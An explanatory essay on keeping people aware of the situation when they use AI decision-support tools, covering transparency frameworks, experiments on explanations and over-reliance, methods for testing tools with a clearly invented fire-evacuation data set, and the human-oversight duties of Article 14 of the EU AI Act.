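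Researchers disagree about whether it is practical to show people information about an AI while they are using it. Endsley argues that people need more of this live transparency as systems learn and change, because their mental models of the systems will often be out of date. The National Academies cite Miller (2021), who thinks operators under pressure will be too busy to evaluate the AI, and so need the information in briefings before a mission or reviews after it. The right time probably depends on the information. A commander can learn in training that a tool was built for forest fires, but the age of the latest wind reading has to be on the screen.

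### Two frameworks for deciding what to show

The agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, applies Endsley's levels to what an AI system displays about itself. (This is not the Chen of the nuclear control room study.) In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its predictions, the chance of success and any uncertainty about them.

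Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, instead start with what each user needs to know about the AI, which they recommend identifying through goal-directed task analysis. They sort these needs into what the AI did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in other circumstances. The table applies both frameworks to the fire tool at the start of the evacuation.

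| Level | Agent transparency model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: get everyone out. Plan: evacuate by road | Output: evacuate by road. Input: fire 6 km away, moving at 2 km/h |
| 2 | The town has only one road. Leaving takes two hours, and the fire needs three | The tool preferred the road to sheltering in the town because its goal is to get everyone out and there is enough time |
| 3 | The evacuation should finish an hour before the fire arrives, with an 85% chance of success | The advice would change if the fire moved faster than 3 km/h |

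The frameworks overlap a good deal but differ on some details. Chen and her colleagues put the system's goals at Level 1, for instance, while Sanneman and Shah put them at Level 2 because goals help to explain actions.

The larger difference is at Level 3, where Sanneman and Shah add counterfactuals, statements of what would happen if something changed. A user can reason forward from a change ("What if the wind doubles?") or backward from an outcome ("What would have to happen before sheltering became the better plan?"). The uninformed commander needed an answer to the second kind of question. A reassuring forecast that the evacuation will finish an hour early does not include the speed at which the evacuation would fail.

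A screen can't show every counterfactual. The evacuation could also fail because of a broken-down bus, a fallen tree or residents who refuse to leave. Task analysis helps the designer choose which to show, but someone still has to guess in advance which changes are likely enough to matter.

Both frameworks deal mainly with awareness of the AI, which Sanneman and Shah say is only a subset of situation awareness. A user could know everything about a tool's goals, reasoning and forecasts and still not notice smoke on the wrong side of the town.

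### What people do with a more transparent AI

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the agent transparency model on people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level gave basic information about the plans, the middle one added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added projections and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

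According to figures quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so this highest level of transparency helped people mainly when the agent was wrong. Participants also trusted the agent more as transparency increased, and their workload and response times did not rise.

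This is encouraging for decision support, because the person often has some fact that the tool lacks. But users have a strong reason to read whatever an agent displays when it is wrong in three missions out of eight. People who have seen a tool give good advice for months may read its display less carefully.

Other experiments found drawbacks. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different screen, performance was again best at the highest level and workload did not rise, but people took significantly longer to respond. Helldin and colleagues (2014) showed the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors to people classifying targets. Their participants classified targets better and trusted the system more, but were slower and had a higher workload.

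These results concern decisions, and better decisions do not prove better awareness. Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness directly, with SAGAT-style questions, while people watched for threats and monitored a robot that carried a squad's supplies. People understood the robot's behaviour better (Level 2) and predicted it better (Level 3) when the display included the robot's projections as well as its reasoning. Their Level 1 scores did not change, workload did not rise, and information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effect on comprehension was modest, with display type accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. The questions were about the robot, so they measured agent awareness and not how well people understood the area they were watching.

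Few studies of transparency have measured situation awareness. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed the work of these American research groups and found only one study that did, by Selkowitz and her colleagues. In a later review of 15 studies, cited by the National Academies, Wickens and colleagues found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. The National Academies add that the studies varied widely in what they displayed, so it is still unclear which information helps.

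Adding detail to an explanation can cancel its benefit. In a simulation by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason ("Dense fog ahead"), and others saw the reason and the age of the report behind it ("Dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). People who saw just the reason were less complacent about accepting the agent's suggestions and chose better routes than those who saw only the suggestion. Those who also saw the report's age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and said they trusted the agent more.

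This complicates Endsley's advice, because the age of information is one of the cues she wants designers to restore. The researchers attribute it to the ambiguity of "1 hour", which could mean that the fog has probably cleared or that someone has confirmed the fog. "Report is an hour old and may be out of date" might have worked better, though nobody tested that wording.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about both routes. This time the agent's reasons brought no clear benefit and seemed to hurt the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. Perhaps people who can already see why one route is better gain little from a reason, and those inclined to accept advice stop checking the routes themselves once they are given one.

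### Explanations that people skip, or trust too much

An explanation can help only if people read it. In an online study of decision support with explanations, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were surprised that participants in many cases spent little time on the explanations. Users may therefore miss errors that a designer expected the explanation to help them catch.

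People who read an explanation can become too trusting of the AI. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust even when they contained no meaningful new information. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators used an AI to help decide which ideas should advance. They were more likely to follow the AI when it gave recommendations, and even more likely when it added written explanations. The increase was largest when the AI advised them to reject an idea, so they rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

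The asymmetry may arise because almost any new idea has a fault that an AI can describe convincingly, and an evaluator who reads about the fault may not ask whether it is serious. Such an explanation gives the user a reason to agree without the facts needed to disagree. If the fire tool correctly explains that "the road is clear and the fire is distant", the uninformed commander becomes more confident but still doesn't know the margin.

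### Showing the situation instead of explaining the advice

Designers can also show the user the situation the AI is reasoning about instead of explaining its reasoning. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh of Georgia Tech tested this with a simulated Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023). Participants looked at six charts of a probe's planned descent and decided whether to go ahead or abort. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. Some had first seen the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and had judged whether it was safe to attempt a landing.

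In the first phase, with 90 people, the AI was always right. Before they saw its recommendation, participants with information about the conditions made the right decision about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with about 60 to 85% for those without it. After they saw the recommendation, both groups were right about 90% of the time, and the difference was no longer significant. The AI's correct advice therefore hid a difference in how well the two groups could judge the landing for themselves.

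In the second phase, with another 90 people, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with it overall (*p* = 0.08), but people who had seen the conditions were less likely to follow it when it was wrong (*p* = 0.0006). They still followed wrong advice about 40% of the time, and they reported more effort and mental demand.

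The test gave the extra information an advantage, because the AI failed in certain weather and one of the extra screens showed the weather. In real work, nobody knows beforehand which part of the situation will cause the tool to fail. Srivastava and colleagues also used agreement with the AI to measure shared situation awareness. This is crude, because two people can agree for different reasons, and a person who agrees with a wrong AI is not well informed.

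*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared this approach with explanations, again using an AI that was right 60% of the time. The explanation was one sentence naming the charts behind the recommendation, such as "The heating over time looks risky". The 180 participants saw the conditions, the explanation, both or neither. Those who saw neither made the right final decision about 70% of the time. The others were right about 80% of the time, with no significant difference between the kinds of help.

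People who saw only the explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often than those who saw the conditions. Srivastava and Feigh take this as a sign that explanations encourage reliance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They report *p* < 0.0001 for the overall difference between the groups, but the *F* statistic in the same table (3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a *p* of about 0.02. They also reused data from two groups in the earlier experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to see the new explanations.

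The equal scores are still useful to designers. Explaining a complex model is difficult and expensive, and the explanation may not accurately describe what the model does. Showing users the data that went into the model is often much easier, and it informs them about the task as well as the AI.

### Asking for the person's assessment first

Endsley warns that even a transparent display will not help people whose attention is elsewhere. One remedy is to make users form their own view before they see the tool's recommendation. They then have to look at the situation, and they do not anchor on the recommendation.

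The Mars experiments provide some evidence for such designs. The participants who followed wrong advice less often had judged the conditions before they saw the descent charts. But they had also seen more information than the others, and either difference could explain the benefit. Every participant decided on the landing before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the experiments cannot show what deciding first adds. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the same information and show half of them the recommendation from the start.

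It is unclear whether making people do more with the information helps. Srivastava and colleagues required some participants to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or maybe. In both phases, this made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI, and these participants tended to report more mental demand and frustration. In the later paper, marking the charts accounted for most of the extra time people took. It also significantly affected the accuracy of their final decisions (*p* = 0.014), an effect that Srivastava and Feigh do not discuss.

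Some designers go further and withhold the recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the tool presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to weigh it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) applies this to guessing from 20 facts about a person whether their income is above the median. In a pretest, people had trouble understanding the evidence as bar charts, so the researchers added written descriptions. A drawback of this approach is that evidence takes more skill to read than a recommendation.

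Whether an assessment is worth the extra work depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that assessing first lowers the share of wrong recommendations that people follow from 60% to 40%. If the AI is wrong in 40% of cases, as in the second Mars phase, this prevents 8 errors in every 100 decisions (0.4 × 0.2). If it is wrong in 1% of cases, this prevents one error in every 500 decisions, and users have to make an assessment all 500 times. Many would soon resent the work, or type in anything to get to the recommendation.

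This calculation leaves out what the user learns while the tool is right. In the first Mars phase, the AI gave no wrong advice, yet people who had seen the conditions were better at judging the landing without the AI. The fire commander also needs to be able to judge the situation without the tool when the wind changes.

A designer could try to get most of this benefit quickly by asking only about the facts on which the advice depends. Before displaying "evacuate by road", the fire tool could ask how long the commander expects the fire to take to reach the road, and how long the town needs to leave. Answering would take perhaps half a minute, and a commander who answered "three hours" and "two hours" would know the margin was one hour. Even two questions would take too long in a task where people have only seconds to act, such as avoiding a collision.

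## How to test a decision support tool for its effect on awareness

Asking commanders two questions about the fire before the tool gives its advice might keep them informed, or they might come to answer without much thought. To find out, testers have to watch commanders use the tool, measure what they know about the fire, and see what they do when the tool fails.

### Setting up the test

Testers should start with a goal-directed task analysis of the commander's role. They should finish it before they study the tool's screen, or they will tend to write questions about what the screen displays. For the evacuation tool, the list of what commanders need to know should include the town's shelters, which the tool ignores, and a few facts about the tool itself, such as when it last ran its calculations.

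Evaluators then write questions at each level of awareness. A Level 1 question might be how fast the fire is moving, and a Level 2 question how fast it would have to move for the plan to fail. At Level 3, they could ask when the fire will reach the road if nothing changes.

Smith and colleagues used yes-or-no questions to keep the difficulty similar, and paid participants for every correct answer. But someone who knows nothing can still get about half of these questions right by guessing. If people either know an answer or guess, the share they know is twice the score, minus 100%. A fall in the score from 80% to 65% then means that the share they know fell from 60% to 30%, which is twice the drop in the score. Questions with numerical answers mostly avoid this problem.

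Testers also need enough answers to detect an effect. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), an experiment with vibrating warnings for people playing a video game in a self-driving car, cites Endsley's advice to present each question at least 30 times. The researchers presented theirs about 30 to 80 times and still suspected that they had too few answers to detect some effects. If two groups of 40 people each answer a question once and about 60% are right, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 21 percentage points either way. Testers can therefore detect only a large loss from a single question, so the main comparison should pool the questions at each level.

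Next, testers randomly assign people to handle the same scenarios with or without the tool. After a long run of good advice, the tool either gives wrong advice or stops working. Each person can be surprised only once. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Testers should therefore use different people for the wrong advice and the breakdown, and show nobody a failure in training.

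It is unclear how long a tool has to work reliably in a test before it fails. In the air traffic simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with low automation, and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. By contrast, staff may use a tool for months before it first lets an error through.

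Testers should score decisions, awareness and recovery separately. Recovery means how soon a person notices that something is wrong and reaches a sound decision.

They should also retest both groups in the simulator after one group has used the tool at work for several weeks. An early test may make the tool look worse than it is, because new users spend some of their attention on learning it. It may also make the tool look better than it is, because users may check less as they gain experience, and only a later test can show which effect is larger.

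### An invented data set

Suppose 80 fire commanders take part, and half of them use the tool. Each handles 20 simulated fires, in which the tool's advice is always right, and answers questions during several freezes. Then, in a final fire, the wind changes. The tool gives wrong advice to 20 of its users and goes blank for the other 20. Commanders without the tool face the same two versions of the fire, 20 in each.

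| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the first 20 fires | 80% | 92% |
| Correct answers at Level 1 | 80% | 82% |
| Correct answers at Level 2 | 72% | 58% |
| Correct answers at Level 3 | 62% | 44% |
| Correct decision in the fire where the tool is wrong | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct order within ten minutes in the fire where the tool goes blank | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

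A buyer who looked only at accuracy in the first 20 fires would see wrong decisions fall from 20% to 8%. The tool would seem to prevent three in five errors, and the buyer would see no reason from that figure to test further.

In the other rows, commanders with the tool read the screen as well as those without it but knew less about what the readings meant and what would happen next. They scored 14 points lower at Level 2 and 18 points lower at Level 3. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, each difference is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence on failures is weaker because each commander faced only one. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference is just significant for wrong advice (*p* = 0.048) but not for the breakdown (*p* = 0.08).

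The buyer might still be right to buy the tool. Good advice raises the share of correct decisions by 12 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 35, from 80% to 45%. Ignoring breakdowns, the tool therefore increases the number of correct decisions unless it is wrong in more than about a quarter of fires (0.12 ÷ 0.47). But if a correct decision lost to wrong advice matters ten times as much as one gained from good advice, the limit drops to about 3% (0.12 ÷ 3.62).

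The fuller test can also help designers decide what to change, because it shows where awareness fell. Commanders with the tool did not do worse at Level 1, so larger figures or more data would probably not help. Answers to individual questions can narrow the problem down. Suppose 26 of the 40 commanders without the tool knew the speed at which the evacuation would fail, but only 10 of the 40 with it did. The designer could display that speed beside the fire's present speed, or show the advice only after commanders have estimated the time available.

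A different pattern would call for a different change:

- If users knew the margin but had forgotten the shelters, the recommendation has probably narrowed their attention to the road. The tool could also display the best alternative plan.
- If they did not know how old the calculation was, the tool could display its age or recalculate whenever the wind changes.
- If Level 1 scores had fallen, the advice panel might be drawing their eyes away from the map, which an eye tracker could check.

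Any of these changes could fail or lower the 92%, so the testers have to repeat the comparison. They need new commanders because the first group has seen the tool fail.

### How large a loss is acceptable

No single figure suits every tool, because some facts matter more than others. Forgetting the fire's exact position may be harmless if commanders always have a paper map within reach, but not knowing when the plan will fail is much more serious if nobody else is checking.

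The recovery test is a better basis for a limit than the awareness scores because it can use a deadline from the job itself. If a change of wind leaves ten minutes to redirect people, the test can measure how many commanders do so in that time. The awareness scores then help explain why some do not.

With any measure, evaluators should set the largest acceptable loss of awareness before the test, and pass the tool only if the data rule out a larger loss. Suppose the limit at Level 2 is 10 points. The invented tool fails because its loss could be from about 7 to 21 points. A tool with a measured loss of 4 points, give or take 7, would also fail, because the true loss could be 11. This second loss is not statistically significant, so a vendor could truthfully report "no significant loss of awareness". Without a limit set in advance, the easiest way to get such a result is to test very few people.

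The fire service should probably set the limit, with advice from its commanders, because it has to answer for the outcome. Commanders know which facts they use, but their approval alone is not enough because people are poor judges of their own awareness. The vendor should not choose the limit, since it gains from a generous one. Residents bear much of the risk and have no say in the purchase, which is a reason to have an outside regulator review the limit.

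The service should also record which losses of awareness it accepts. If it has agreed that commanders need not remember the shelters' capacity, an inquiry could not fairly blame a commander for not knowing it. This would give commanders some protection from being judged in hindsight, which worries Dekker.

### An air traffic control study that used SAGAT

Willems and Heiney (2002) came fairly close to this kind of test in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*. Sixteen certified American controllers handled simulated traffic in three conditions: with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, and with a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. Each controller worked with lighter and heavier traffic, both as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as the data controller, who plans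 ahead and assists.

The summary of the results resembles the invented data. More automation lowered awareness, and where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated performance better with more automation.

The detailed results are less clear. Most effects of automation on awareness were not statistically significant, and they differed in direction. On questions about the whole sector, such as which aircraft were not following their instructions, scores tended to fall as automation increased. On the SAGAT questions, controllers were least aware of each aircraft's next waypoint with the electronic strips, and did better with either paper or the fuller tool. Willems and Heiney found no effect of automation at Level 3, where a tool that predicts conflicts should perhaps matter most.

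Some of the difficulty came from the method. The researchers could not pause the air traffic computer, so they asked the SAGAT questions only at the end of each scenario, after 33 to 40 minutes. Controllers placed only about 20% of aircraft correctly on a blank map and recalled fewer than 20% of call signs. Willems and Heiney concluded that asking controllers to recall such details would add nothing to future studies. Testers should try out their questions on a few experts first, because a question that hardly anyone can answer without the tool cannot show a loss of awareness with it.

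The scoring could also favor controllers who remembered fewer aircraft. After the map, the researchers asked controllers only about the aircraft they had remembered, so a controller who remembered three aircraft well could outscore one who remembered ten less thoroughly. Willems and Heiney use this to explain why controllers seemed more aware of some instructions when traffic was heavier.

The study also suggests that controllers would be least likely to use the planning tool in heavy traffic, when they most needed it. Accuracy scores would not reveal this problem. In heavy traffic, data controllers had to turn from the tool to help their radar controllers. Controllers also trusted the tool least at these times, although its calculations had not changed.

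None of the three conditions involved wrong advice or a breakdown, so the study could not measure recovery from either. The controllers had also never used the tool before, and Willems and Heiney wanted the test repeated with experienced users.

### What recent studies measured

Recent work on AI advisers often uses Endsley's terms without measuring anyone's awareness. Four examples from 2025 and 2026 come from emergency medicine, cybersecurity, aviation and military intelligence.

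Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about their work and their views on AI. The researchers used the three levels of situation awareness to describe what ambulance crews need to know and how AI might interfere with it, but did not build a tool or measure awareness. Nine clinicians feared that colleagues would rely too much on AI and lose their skills, and 19 worried about its accuracy.

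The interviews would still be useful for the first step of a test. Nineteen clinicians compared the information they get from dispatchers to a game of telephone, and one had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. A good scenario for testing a tool that advises ambulance crews would therefore start with a misleading dispatch report. The tool's recommendation would make sense given the report, and testers could see whether the crew noticed that the patient's condition didn't match the report.

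Cybersecurity analysts have to decide which of many alerts point to real attacks. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) turns Endsley's three levels into layers of data. The first layer is the alert, the second adds the chain of events around it, and the third adds a forecast of the attack. An algorithm then ranked the alerts, and no human analysts took part.

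On one of two sets of recorded attacks, adding the chain of events put up to 75 percentage points more of the attack-related items in the top five than simpler methods did. Adding forecasts could improve the average rank of these items from 22.0 to 8.5, but the benefit depended on how far ahead the forecasts went. Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that richer information does not always improve the checking of alerts. They call the information "cyber situational awareness", but in Endsley's terms it is data that could support awareness. An analyst who receives a well-ranked list may understand the attack better, or may work down the list without understanding the attack any better.

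*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator. The model reads the aircraft's data, the weather and the manuals, and advises the pilot in an emergency. Three professional pilots tried it on a suspected fuel leak and on a hydraulic failure during a landing approach. They liked its suggestions for where to divert, and those who followed its advice resolved the situation faster than those who didn't.

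Schlichting and colleagues say the pilots' responses highlight the system's potential to improve situational awareness, but they did not measure awareness. A pilot who accepts advice without working out the problem would probably also decide faster. In the hydraulic failure, the model recommended landing despite weakened brakes and flight controls. A freeze just after the pilot agreed could have tested whether the pilot knew how much braking was left.

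The military study is at an earlier stage. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant that runs without an internet connection and answers questions from a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. The assistant and four image analysts, who had only the manual, took the same ten-question test. The assistant scored 8, three analysts scored 10, and one scored 8. The assistant took 7.1 minutes, and the analysts averaged 26.5. When the assistant also had to justify its answers, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking them, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

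The analysts have not yet worked with the assistant. When they do, the researchers plan to measure workload, usability, trust and willingness to adopt it. All four could improve while the analysts came to understand the images less well. Switching the assistant off after each report and asking the analysts a few questions about the image would measure their understanding with little extra effort.

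Interviews and prototypes are a reasonable way to begin, and none of these researchers set out to run a full evaluation, but measuring awareness is practical even in a small study. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people search a cluttered room with a robot dog. Half saw the robot's position and route through augmented-reality glasses, and half saw them on a phone. The researchers froze the task three times and each time asked two questions for each level of awareness, one about the robot and one about the surroundings, such as whether a toy car would cross in front of the participant or behind.

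The glasses helped people perceive where the robot was. At the first freeze, 13 of 15 people with glasses knew its location, compared with 7 of 15 with phones. The glasses did not help people understand or predict what the robot was doing, and did not improve awareness of the surroundings at any level. People with glasses looked less at the map, but seem to have shifted much of that attention to the graphics. A questionnaire might have been misleading, since people with glasses tended to feel more confident of noticing unexpected changes (*p* = 0.09).

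Qu and colleagues compared two displays, so they did not test what people would know without either display, or after a failure. With 15 people in each group, they could also have missed moderate differences.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that carries extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must also supply them in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

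- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies the relevant technical standards before the requirements take effect.

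The five points are mostly about agent awareness, or knowledge of the AI system. None of them requires the overseer to understand the situation the system is advising on. The duty to monitor comes closest, because it includes detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, and a commander often needs to know something about a fire to recognise bad advice about it.

Article 14 requires the means for awareness, but does not expressly require evidence that anyone is aware. The vendor of the invented fire tool could clearly explain its limitations, warn users about automation bias, and provide buttons to override and stop it. The vendor would then have a good case on most of the five points, even though 11 of 20 users made the wrong decision when the tool was wrong.

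A provider cannot guarantee what a tired commander will understand, so it is sensible to ask only that people be "enabled". But the provider can show how a sample of commanders performed in a simulator, so this reason does not rule out a duty to test.

The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system gives regulators some basis for asking for such results. However, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective oversight. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether people would know when to press it requires a trial in which the system goes wrong.

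Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because this rule covers what people do, it is easier to check than one about what they are enabled to do, but compliance still does not show what they know. Two people who both start from the system's match could make the same mistake, so the second check adds most if the second person looks at the evidence before seeing the system's match.
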